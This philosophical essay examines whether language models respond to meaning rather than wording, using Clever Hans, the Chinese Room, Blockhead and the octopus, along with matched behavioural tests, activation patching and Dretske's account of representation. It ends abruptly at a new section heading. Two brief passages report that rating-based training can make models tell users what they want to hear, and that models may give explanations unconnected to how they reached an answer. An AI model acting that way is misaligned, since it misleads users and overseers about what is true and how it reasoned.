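# Semantic sensitivity in language models: what it is and how to test for it from a model's internal computation

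## What semantic sensitivity means

Semantic sensitivity is a system's responsiveness to the meaning of its inputs, as opposed to their wording. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" have the same meaning despite their different wording, while "the man bit the dog" uses exactly the same words as the first sentence but reports a different event. A program that only counts words would treat the first and third sentences as identical and the second as different. A reader who understands the sentences would instead group the first two together.

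A system is semantically sensitive when the meaning of its inputs and internal states helps explain what it does with them. Meaning only has to be part of the explanation, so surface form (which words occur, in what order and how often) may also explain a good deal. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, calls semantic sensitivity an important component of intelligence. His subject is large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. He worries that such a model could converse fluently without being semantically sensitive at all.

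Sorting the three sentences correctly is evidence of semantic sensitivity, but a system can do it without being semantically sensitive. A machine that looked up each sentence in a table of correct answers would do as well as the reader. The definition concerns why a system responds as it does, and philosophers have described a few cases, one real and the rest imaginary, in which something performs well for the wrong reason.

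### Four mimics

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Oskar Pfungst describes giving the horse the same kinds of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the tests knowing the total, he got 29 of 31. With numerals on cards, Hans was right 8% of the time when nobody else could see the card and 98% of the time when the questioner could. Large blinders had a similar effect. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 tests where he could.

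Hans was watching people's heads. He started tapping when a questioner leaned forward slightly to follow his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly at the right number. Few questioners knew they were making these movements. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making them on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Hans was remarkably good at reading the movements, but he did not use the meaning of the question.

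Pfungst needed only better-controlled observation of behaviour to find this out, but the imaginary cases are harder to expose. *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), argues against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the stories it answers questions about. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the story is about.

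The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system (man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols) understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man might contain a second subsystem that does understand Chinese, but Searle thinks this assumes the point in dispute. For semantic sensitivity, who understands, if anyone, matters less than the fact that the rules refer only to the symbols' shapes. The symbols' meanings presumably guided whoever wrote the rules, but they play no part in how the man applies them.

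Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses sensibly without a human being in it to distract us. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists every one of them in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and stores the list in a machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of those. It will reply sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour. The list would be extremely long but finite, and a longer test would only need a longer list. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes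 a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun and put it on the list.

Block concludes that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because of how they produce that behaviour. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up a stored conversation, rule intelligence out, not that intelligence requires human-like processing. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose psychology works on quite different principles, and he thinks calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. He admits that he cannot say much about what processing richer than lookup would consist of.

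In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's inference. He argues that Blockhead's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, Block has not found a case of faultless behaviour without intelligence, and Block's argument that inner processes matter loses its main support. Blockhead would still illustrate how a system can give sensible answers without its internal processing depending on meaning.

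*Climbing towards NLU* (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, 2020) describes the most recent of the four mimics, which is also the closest to a language model. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to each of A's messages. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages. When A is chased by a bear and begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to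 send.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand e is to recover i. Intents are about things outside language, such as windows, bank accounts and bears. In their view, a learner that sees only expressions, like the octopus, cannot learn the intents, however many expressions it sees. They also expected this to show in behaviour. A demonstration of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed in A's plea about the bear.

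Later models do much better, so their performance no longer gives much support to the prediction that the octopus would give itself away. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out that models already gave plausible replies to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. They therefore retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch, though they go on to argue that some models' internal states do connect with the world. Grzankowski uses their version word for word but attributes it to Bender and Koller. The change matters to the argument because Bender and Koller's octopus would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversational test, while the one in the retelling might pass every test its correspondents could set, leaving doubt only about what lies behind its messages.

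### Flexibility without semantic sensitivity

Grzankowski finds two separate defects in these cases. The Chinese Room and Blockhead are inflexible, because they learn nothing and are exactly as good as the tables and flowcharts their makers gave them. They also lack semantic sensitivity. If inflexibility were our only reason for hesitating to call them intelligent, a defender of language models could reply that the models are clearly flexible, as researchers at Microsoft argued about GPT-4 in 2023. The octopus case answers that reply, because the octopus is flexible and lacks only semantic sensitivity. It learns as it goes, generalises across words that appear in similar contexts, and composes sentences that B never sent.

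The two properties therefore need separate tests. A model that solves a problem unlike anything in its training data has shown flexibility, but the octopus might have done the same. Grzankowski accepts that language models have made important progress on flexibility and learning. His remaining worry is that they lack semantic sensitivity, though he is hopeful about that too.

The octopus attends only to statistical patterns by stipulation, which limits what the example can show. It is an empirical question whether a real system could become that good at prediction without coming to use some of its internal states because of what they mean. Grzankowski allows for a predictor that does use its states this way. He draws a comparison with a theory of human vision on which the brain works by computing and minimising errors of prediction. If that theory is true, it doesn't follow that seeing a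 cup is merely error minimisation, since minimising errors may be how we see the cup. Similarly, predicting the next word might be one way of being a competent user of language. On his account, the octopus falls short because it only predicts.

Grzankowski considers the suggestion that the octopus "likely does not comprehend that the signals possess meaning". He attributes this to Bender and Koller, though the sentence comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling. He thinks the suggestion is roughly on the right track, but that such comprehension is too demanding a condition. Comprehending signals as meaningful is already much of what an intelligent language user does, so the condition amounts to saying that the octopus must be an intelligent language user in order to be one, which gives an investigator nothing to look for. Bender and Koller's own condition, that a listener recover the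 speaker's intent, is more specific and less obviously circular. But it still seems to describe what a competent speaker achieves, and leaves open what goes on inside a system that achieves it.

Grzankowski replaces this with a weaker requirement for cognition, that a system manipulate meaningful signals at least partly because of their meanings. A system could meet this requirement with respect to one internal state, long before anyone would say it knows English, so the requirement is not circular. To explain how a meaning could affect a physical process at all, he draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents something when a system uses the state because of what it indicates.

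He does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence or cognition. He finds it very plausible that cognition needs processing of this kind, so a system without it would be missing something important. A system that had it would show what he calls a real spark of intelligence, but he does not say that this would make it intelligent. He also does not require the system to work as people do, and is open to intelligence in silicon and to intelligence quite alien to ours.

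Consciousness is a separate question, since a system might process signals because of what they mean without having any conscious experience. Some people deny that this would amount to understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that understanding requires awareness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) argues instead that a system can grasp the structure of meanings without experiencing them. The paper agrees with Searle that the Chinese Room does not understand Chinese, but attributes this to the rulebook's lack of real sensitivity to meaning, not to the absence of experience. We can investigate semantic sensitivity without settling this dispute, because even if Penrose is right, experiments can address whether meaning helps to explain a machine's behaviour.

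### How a language model computes

Grzankowski distinguishes two ways of studying a model. "Black-box Interpretability" uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while "Inner Interpretability" examines what happens between them. The second requires a rough understanding of how the model works internally.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which revises the vector at every token position. The vector computed at one layer and one position for a given input is called an activation. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still study because it is small enough to analyze in detail, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. If "The dog bit the man." is six tokens, counting the full stop, the layers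 produce 6 × 12 × 768 = 55,296 numbers.

Within a layer, some of the revision happens at each position separately. Components called attention heads do the rest by copying information from earlier positions to later ones. For a position i, a head computes a weight a<sub>ij</sub> for every position j up to and including i. The weights add up to one and depend on the activations at i and j. The head then forms the weighted sum Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, where v<sub>j</sub> is a vector it derives from the activation at j, and the model adds the result to the activation at i. A head that copied information about "dog" to the position of "bit" would be moving the kind of information that distinguishes a biter from a victim. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every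 possible next token.

The weights, the adjustable numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input, come from training. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context. The procedure repeats this over hundreds of billions of words, and nobody writes in a rule about dogs or biting. Developers usually train chatbots further, for example on people's ratings of their answers. Next-token training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. "Coconut" may well lie near "mango", but that alone doesn't show semantic sensitivity, since the octopus could have noticed the same resemblance.

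After training, a model's weights stay fixed, but its activations change with each input. Reading an activation means recording its value, which a researcher can do exactly because a model is a program. The researcher then looks for a pattern in the numbers. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, using sentences built like the ones about the dog and the man. They took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and paired each with a passive version that had the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version with the roles swapped ("The author saved the lawyer"). They ran the sentences through four models and compared the activations. For the three models that process text from left to right, they used the activation at the full stop, because such a model has not processed the whole sentence until then.

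If meaning dominated, the original sentence should have resembled its passive version more than it resembled the swapped one. Overall, the similarities followed grammatical construction and did not reflect whether the roles were the same or reversed, whereas people's similarity ratings did. Some attention heads, however, reliably captured who did what to whom, whatever the construction, so the answer depended on which part of the model the researchers examined. The models were small by present standards, with at most 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and were not trained on human ratings, so the result may not carry over to the chatbots people use now.

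Reading an activation can show that it contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Hans could see the numeral on a card in front of him, but it made no difference to his tapping. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to stop the computation partway, overwrite some of the numbers in the activation, and let the remaining layers run. For example, one could run a model on "The man bit the dog", replace the activation at one layer and position with one recorded from "The dog bit the man", and see whether the model's answer about who needs a bandage switches from the dog to the man. Pfungst ran a similar test on Hans when he kept the sum at 3 plus 4 and moved only his head.

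## What conversation can and cannot show

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, on new problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. Their paper of about 150 pages, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), was one of the most thorough attempts of its time to judge from a model's replies whether the model was intelligent. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's.

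Grzankowski's main example of Black-box Interpretability is the paper on GPT-4 by Bubeck's team, which he thinks is a serious one. Its tests go far beyond those of the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who asked a model called LaMDA about itself and concluded from its statements that it was sentient. Bubeck's team treated the ability to combine information from different fields as a key measure of intelligence, so they asked GPT-4 for unusual combinations. This also made it less likely that the model was repeating an answer from its training text. The team also reported mistakes, including a wrong formula in a conversation about undergraduate mathematics, but they judged from the rest of that conversation that GPT-4 understood the concepts. They described their approach as somewhat subjective and informal.

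Grzankowski has two worries about inferring intelligence in this way. One is that the tests come from research on children and animals, where we already know a good deal about what is being tested. The other is that a mimic could pass them.

### Tests made for children and crows

In a typical false-belief test, a child has to say where a character will look for cookies that someone moved while the character was away. If the child points to the old hiding place, we conclude that she is reasoning about what the character believes. Grzankowski points out that the pointing doesn't support this conclusion by itself. We also rely on our confidence that adults pass such tests by reasoning, and on our knowledge from evolutionary biology and brain research that a child's brain works much like an adult's. We rely on similar but more limited knowledge when we judge a crow that bends a piece of straw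 to hook food out of a bottle.

We have no such background for a language model. It runs on silicon, and it has learned from a huge amount of internet text that no child has read. The second difference seems more serious because the internet contains plenty of false-belief tests along with their answers. A model could pass by drawing on those answers, which a four-year-old can't do. Its success might still be due to reasoning, but the tester needs a different argument for that than the one that works for children.

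Grzankowski's worry about mimics would remain even if the tests were entirely new. He suggests someone could adapt Block's machine, which finds its replies in a list of stored conversations, to pass the Microsoft team's tests. He sets aside the size of the list because he only needs the machine to be possible in principle, but the size matters a great deal when assessing a real model.

### Why no real model is a lookup table

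Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the same as GPT-2's. A table covering every possible 1,000-token conversation would need 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block's list is smaller because it includes only sensible replies, but it must cover anything the judge might type. If the judge types half of the tokens, the list still needs at least 50,000<sup>500</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>2,349</sup>. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries.

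Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, uses limits of this kind to defend the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to distinguish it from a person. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that it isn't intelligent, so he requires the machine to reply sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber argues, against Block, that a purely behavioural test can check this condition on the machine's internals if we accept a tiny chance of error and assume that the machine fits inside the universe.

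In his argument, a judge picks *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine passes if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of passing would be below e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. For 1,000 conversations, that is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. So a machine that passes can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, including ones nobody will ever try.

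A conversation that carries *n* bits of information has about 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible versions, and a memorising machine has to store a fixed fraction of them. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold 10<sup>120</sup> bits, and raises this to 10<sup>200</sup> to be safe. The machine's table would exceed even that limit once *n* reached log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>200</sup>, or about 670 bits. English carries about five bits per word, so this is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

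In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) lowers the limit further, to about 27 seconds, by accounting for the speed of light. If the store were as big as the universe, a reply from its far side could not arrive before the conversation ended. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for 5.6 seconds. Some estimates put GPT-4 at 1.7 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each could hold a table for conversations of about nine words.

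We can therefore rule out Blockhead as an account of any real model. Millière and Buckner (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, drawing on studies of what models store and write. Models can memorise only a limited amount of their training text word for word, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in it.

### Shortcuts that fit in a small space

Shieber also concludes that a machine that passes is intelligent, which assumes that replying sensibly without exponential storage is enough for intelligence. It isn't obviously enough for semantic sensitivity, because a rule can be very short and still ignore meaning. For example, the rule "agree with the nearest noun" takes up almost no space and chooses correctly between "is" and "are" in a great many sentences, but it wrongly picks "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Bender and Koller's octopus, which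 predicts messages from statistical patterns, doesn't need an enormous table either.

It's hard to say in advance how much a machine could do with such rules. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson considers a sceptic about machine intelligence who objects that the table needs an astronomical amount of storage. To make this an objection to machines in general, the sceptic would have to show that no program can do much better than the table. Nobody has shown this, and language models are now strong evidence against it. But a small program that passes might use meaning, many shortcuts, or both.

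The sampling step in Shieber's argument also assumes that the judge draws at random from all possible conversations, but real judges tend to ask the kinds of questions people usually ask. A shortcut that works for familiar questions could do very well with real judges and badly on a random sample.

The way models behave today does rule out some unflattering explanations. Millière and Buckner report that by 2025 models reliably passed short, controlled Turing tests. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the systems were not just repeating stored answers, and it is hard to call them inflexible.

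It is less clear whether language models use meaning. This is especially hard to judge from a proof, since a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step from the form of the symbols alone. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and a mathematician who finds one usually has some idea of what the symbols stand for. But the finished proof doesn't show whether the model had any comparable idea.

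### How much everyday use counts for

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject this kind of caution. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. Things that understand and answer questions usually also have knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, so they conclude that ChatGPT has these too and is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They say that hundreds of millions of people have made the same starting observation in billions of interactions, knowing that ChatGPT has no body. They think these observations should outweigh the reactions of a few linguists and philosophers to "a weird little story about an octopus".

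They treat behaviour as evidence of understanding without claiming that understanding consists in behaving a certain way, so they can accept that Blockhead is possible. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer. An innocent person could be standing there, but that bare possibility doesn't make us less confident.

They are right about bare possibilities. But the knife is evidence against Jones only because innocent people rarely stand over corpses holding knives. It would be weak evidence on a film set, where actors often do this. Developers train language models to continue human text as a human would, so the models are directly trained to produce humanlike replies. The same replies would be much stronger evidence from a creature that had never read anything.

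The number of interactions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Billions of judgements would be overwhelming evidence if their errors were independent, but if people share a tendency to infer a mind from fluent sentences, each new conversation will repeat the same error. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at detecting minds. If pressed for a number, they would say well over 99% reliable. They argue that even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies, fooled people only briefly. In the case they find most persuasive, a company vice-president who didn't know he was talking to a program lost patience after four of its sentences.

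People's good record of judging what has a mind comes from judging humans, animals and refrigerators. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that if we detect minds by detecting people, this record is a poor guide to things that might have minds without being people. They answer that we readily ascribe mental states to fictional creatures with bodies quite unlike ours. This shows that we can ascribe minds without relying on a humanlike body, but not that we do so correctly, since fictional creatures have minds because their authors say so. Grzankowski's worry about borrowed tests therefore seems to apply to everyday judgement too.

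In reply to people who compare language models with Clever Hans, they imagine a Clever Mathematician, who makes a few chalk marks, watches his colleagues' faces, and continues with whatever excites them. Unlike Hans, he can prove lemmas and use them to prove theorems. At some point, they say, he is a mathematician, and watching faces is his way of doing mathematics. The example is a good warning against assuming that a low-level description rules out a higher-level one. But Pfungst's method would still show that he depends on what his audience knows, because he would be stuck in front of people who knew no geometry.

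In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend the more modest view that people's readiness to ascribe mental states to chatbots gives us a defeasible reason to do the same, one that further evidence could overturn. They apply this to states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and are much more cautious about consciousness. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argues that we would not need to see a lifelong pen-pal to infer that he had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to refuse to make the same inference about a machine just because it was a machine.

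This differs in emphasis from what Grzankowski wrote alone in 2024. The earlier paper suggests an obvious reply to Harnad, which is that we assume a pen-pal is human, and this supplies the background similarity that a machine lacks. The burden of proof has also shifted since that paper, which treated mimicry as a real possibility that a tester had to address before calling GPT-4 intelligent. In 2025 Grzankowski and three co-authors say that, unless we have special reason to distrust appearances, only chauvinism would lead us to start by denying that a chatbot has a mind. They don't think training on next-word prediction is enough of a reason, because a model may have to reason to predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

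The two positions are still easier to combine than they look. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an undemanding account of belief from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which believing something means having an internal state that has that content and plays the right causal role. If this account is right, someone who ascribes a belief to a model after talking to it is making a reasonable guess about its internal states. That guess may be a good starting point, but internal evidence could support or overturn it.

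### What a mistake shows

It might seem easier to show by conversation that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. In the usual argument, as Grzankowski and colleagues describe it, a model with some capability should succeed at every kind of task for which that capability is enough, so if it fails at one kind, we should be less confident that it has the capability. We would likewise be less confident that a student could do arithmetic if he did well on his own tutor's tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

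They accept this reasoning in principle but think that people often apply it too quickly. A system's competence is what its internal representations and inferences enable it to do, while its performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Tired or distracted people perform below their competence, and a model may do so for different reasons. For example, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. It is also very weak evidence about semantic sensitivity, since a child can know what a strawberry is without being able to spell the word.

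Other mistakes do involve meaning. Many people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and early or small language models often gave the same answer. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead, models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too fast, and that these mistakes don't show a general inability to reason in models any more than they do in people.

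Cappelen and Dever describe a "performance–existence fallacy", which is to conclude from a system's poor performance that it has no mind. One of their examples is the puzzle about a farmer who has to ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river. Given a version in which everything fits in the boat, ChatGPT still described a complicated series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that it had seen the puzzle before, it answered that the farmer should put everything in the boat.

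These examples show that a system can make a mistake and still have the ability in question. The mistakes are still useful evidence for assessing semantic sensitivity. Someone who answers "two" has responded to the familiar outline of the question rather than to the name "Moses". If a model does this, we learn that the meaning of one word made no difference to one answer. To find out whether the meaning could have made a difference, we can ask a follow-up question, such as who built the Ark, or repeat the original with a warning to read it carefully.

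### Matched tests

A single score is hard to interpret because a model can answer correctly by using a shortcut or incorrectly because it was distracted. A set of closely matched questions is more useful, since different shortcuts should produce different patterns of answers.

A tester can start by varying the wording while keeping the meaning fixed. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which mean much the same but share no words. A semantically sensitive system should treat them alike wherever only their meaning matters. The tester also has to fix the context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are nearly interchangeable when the speaker has one dog, but "She dislikes chihuahuas" and "She dislikes dogs" are not, because someone who dislikes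 chihuahuas may be very fond of other dogs.

We can also change the meaning while keeping the wording nearly the same. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" gives the opposite advice, so the system's reply should change to fit the new meaning. Both tests are necessary because a system that gave the same reply to everything would pass the paraphrase test, and one that reacted to any change in wording would at least change its reply when "not" was removed.

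Finally, before running the test, the tester should list the surface explanations that could produce the right answers and work out what each predicts. Suppose we give a model one of the sentences below and ask who needs a bandage.

| Sentence | Answer from meaning | Answer from "pick the last one named" | Answer from "dogs bite men" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | man | man | man |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | man | dog | man |
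| The man bit the dog. | dog | dog | man |
| The dog was bitten by the man. | dog | man | man |

The first sentence alone can't distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same answer. Across the four sentences, each shortcut gets two answers wrong. We should repeat the test with many other verbs and nouns, including pairs in which neither noun is the usual victim, such as a lawyer and an author. The sentences should also be new, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a familiar test with the names changed may be too close to the training text, and that nobody has settled how much novelty is enough.

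We can also measure the model's preference more finely than by reading its reply. Millière and Buckner describe studies of grammar in which researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". We could compare "man" and "dog" in the same way to see, for instance, whether a model that gets all four sentences right is much less confident about the man who bit the dog.

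A more elaborate shortcut could still get all four right, such as "pick the last one named, unless the sentence contains 'by', in which case pick the first". That rule fails on "It was the man that the dog bit", but someone could then add another clause to it. Some surface rule will always fit a finite set of answers. Longer rules are less believable, though, and if a model keeps passing well-designed tests, we have good reason to think it is doing something better than following a surface rule. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model has an internal state that stands for the victim and uses it to answer. But we can use the surface rules that still fit the answers to decide what an internal test should try to distinguish.

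Cappelen and Dever count a model's written explanations of its reasoning as good evidence that it has reasoned, but they accept that a model might give reasons that played no part in producing its answer. When a model writes its steps before answering, the steps become part of its input and can affect what it says next. Because the steps are still text, we would still have to ask whether the model uses their meaning or only their wording.

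## When a state is used because of what it means

Something meaningful can have effects that don't depend on its meaning. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano sings a word that means "love", and the sound shatters a glass. Grzankowski explains that the glass would still have shattered if the same sound had meant something else, and would not have shattered if she had sung about love at a lower pitch.

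Each layer of a language model does arithmetic on numbers, and it would get the same results from the same numbers whatever they stood for. Philosophers call an internal state that has effects in this way a vehicle, and what it represents its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI researchers often use the word "feature" for both, so that it can mean either a direction in a model's activation space or what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Once we separate the two, it is unclear how the content could help explain what the model does, since the vehicle alone seems to cause it.

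### Dretske's answer

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that what an internal state means can explain how the state came to have its role. Grzankowski sets out the argument using an internal state S, a condition F in the system's surroundings and an activity A. In his example, S is a state of an animal's brain, F is the presence of nutritious fruit overhead, and A is raising an arm.

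At first S only indicates F: it reliably occurs when F does. This correlation need not make any difference to the animal. But suppose S sometimes causes the arm to go up. There is usually fruit when S occurs, so the animal usually gets something to eat, and this reward strengthens the connection between S and A. If S had occurred at random, the animal would usually have got nothing and the connection would have faded. So S now causes A because S indicates F, which is what Dretske's account requires for S to represent F.

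Clever Hans illustrates the difference. Presumably some state of his brain indicated the numeral on a card, but it didn't affect his tapping. Another state indicated the jerk of the questioner's head, and training caused this state to stop his tapping, because stopping at that moment earned him a reward. By Dretske's standard, Hans used this second state because of what it meant, but it represented a head movement rather than anything about arithmetic.

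Dretske also distinguishes two kinds of cause, using a thermostat. A metal strip bends as a room cools, closes a circuit and turns on the boiler. The triggering cause explains why the boiler came on at that moment, which is that the temperature fell and the strip bent. The structuring cause explains why a fall in temperature turns on the boiler at all, and not the kitchen light. An engineer connected the strip to the boiler because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. The soprano's glass has no similar history, since nobody made it fragile to that sound because the sound meant "love".

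Grzankowski doesn't think an ordinary computer has a mind, any more than a thermostat does. His example is an 8-bit instruction in which four bits specify an operation and the other four specify a memory address. We can correctly describe it as an instruction to load what is stored at that address. But the bits have this meaning because of the machine's designers, and the same bits could have meant something completely different if the designers had built the machine differently.

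The fruit-gathering animal came to use its state S through learning during its life and natural selection among its ancestors, without an engineer giving it S. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", and they call it "original" when the meaning doesn't depend on an outside designer or interpreter. Grzankowski regards original intentionality as the very beginning of having a mind.

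### Does training recruit states?

People manufacture language models, as they do thermostats, but they don't choose what each internal state will do. That comes out of training.

Suppose that partway through training, a model has an activation that tends to differ depending on whether a man or a dog was bitten. This difference helps predict the word after "so they bandaged the". Adjustments that let the activation influence the prediction correctly will reduce the model's errors, so training will tend to make them, and will do so because of what the activation indicates. Grzankowski concludes that machine learning makes it possible, at least in principle, for an artificial system to have original intentionality.

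Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion in their work on the vector grounding problem, the problem of how a model's vectors could be about anything outside text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) summarises their argument. Things acquire functions through a history of selection for certain effects, as hearts did for pumping blood. Training is a form of selection through learning, so it can give functions to a model's internal states too. If a state has the function of representing F, its occurrence without F is an error.

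Training differs from natural selection, which favours some existing variants over others, because it calculates which way to adjust each weight of a single model. But animal learning doesn't always involve competing variants either. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, a function needs only a process that stabilises a behaviour because of its results. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) lists three such processes from Shea's work: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Training a model seems to be a clear case of learning from feedback.

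All of these accounts make representation depend on the past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman would act just like the man, but he has no history, so on a strict historical account his states, oddly, represent nothing. Shea accepts this for the moment Swampman appears, but adds that his states would come to represent things as he learned from feedback.

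We could similarly imagine a swamp model, whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained model. No measurement of its activations would distinguish it from the trained model, yet on Dretske's account only the trained model would have representations. This coincidence will never happen in practice, but if Dretske is right, showing that a model has representations requires knowing something about its training as well as its internal states.

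### What training rewards

What training selected for also matters. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. Williams, following Shea, argues that this habit survived because the things were usually flies, or nutritious, and not because they were small and black. The frog therefore fails if it catches a small black thing that isn't food.

Williams applies the same reasoning to language models. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the word that actually came next, even if the sentence is false. Training on people's ratings is different because the raters judge whether an answer is helpful and honest, so the answer's meaning affects whether the model becomes more likely to give similar answers.

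Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still says "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks a model trained only on next tokens has the prediction task, while one trained further on ratings can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

I would put less weight on this contrast than Williams does, 

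because raters can only reward answers that seem true to them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

We also can't tell what a model's parts do from the task the whole model was trained on. Facts about capitals help to predict text about capitals, so a model trained only on prediction might still contain a state that it uses because it tracks which city is the capital. Williams accepts this possibility. Herrmann and Levinstein make the more general point that we can't infer how a system achieves a goal from the goal itself. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, yet people came to track the truth about some things, presumably because this helped them reproduce.

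### Titus's case for doubt

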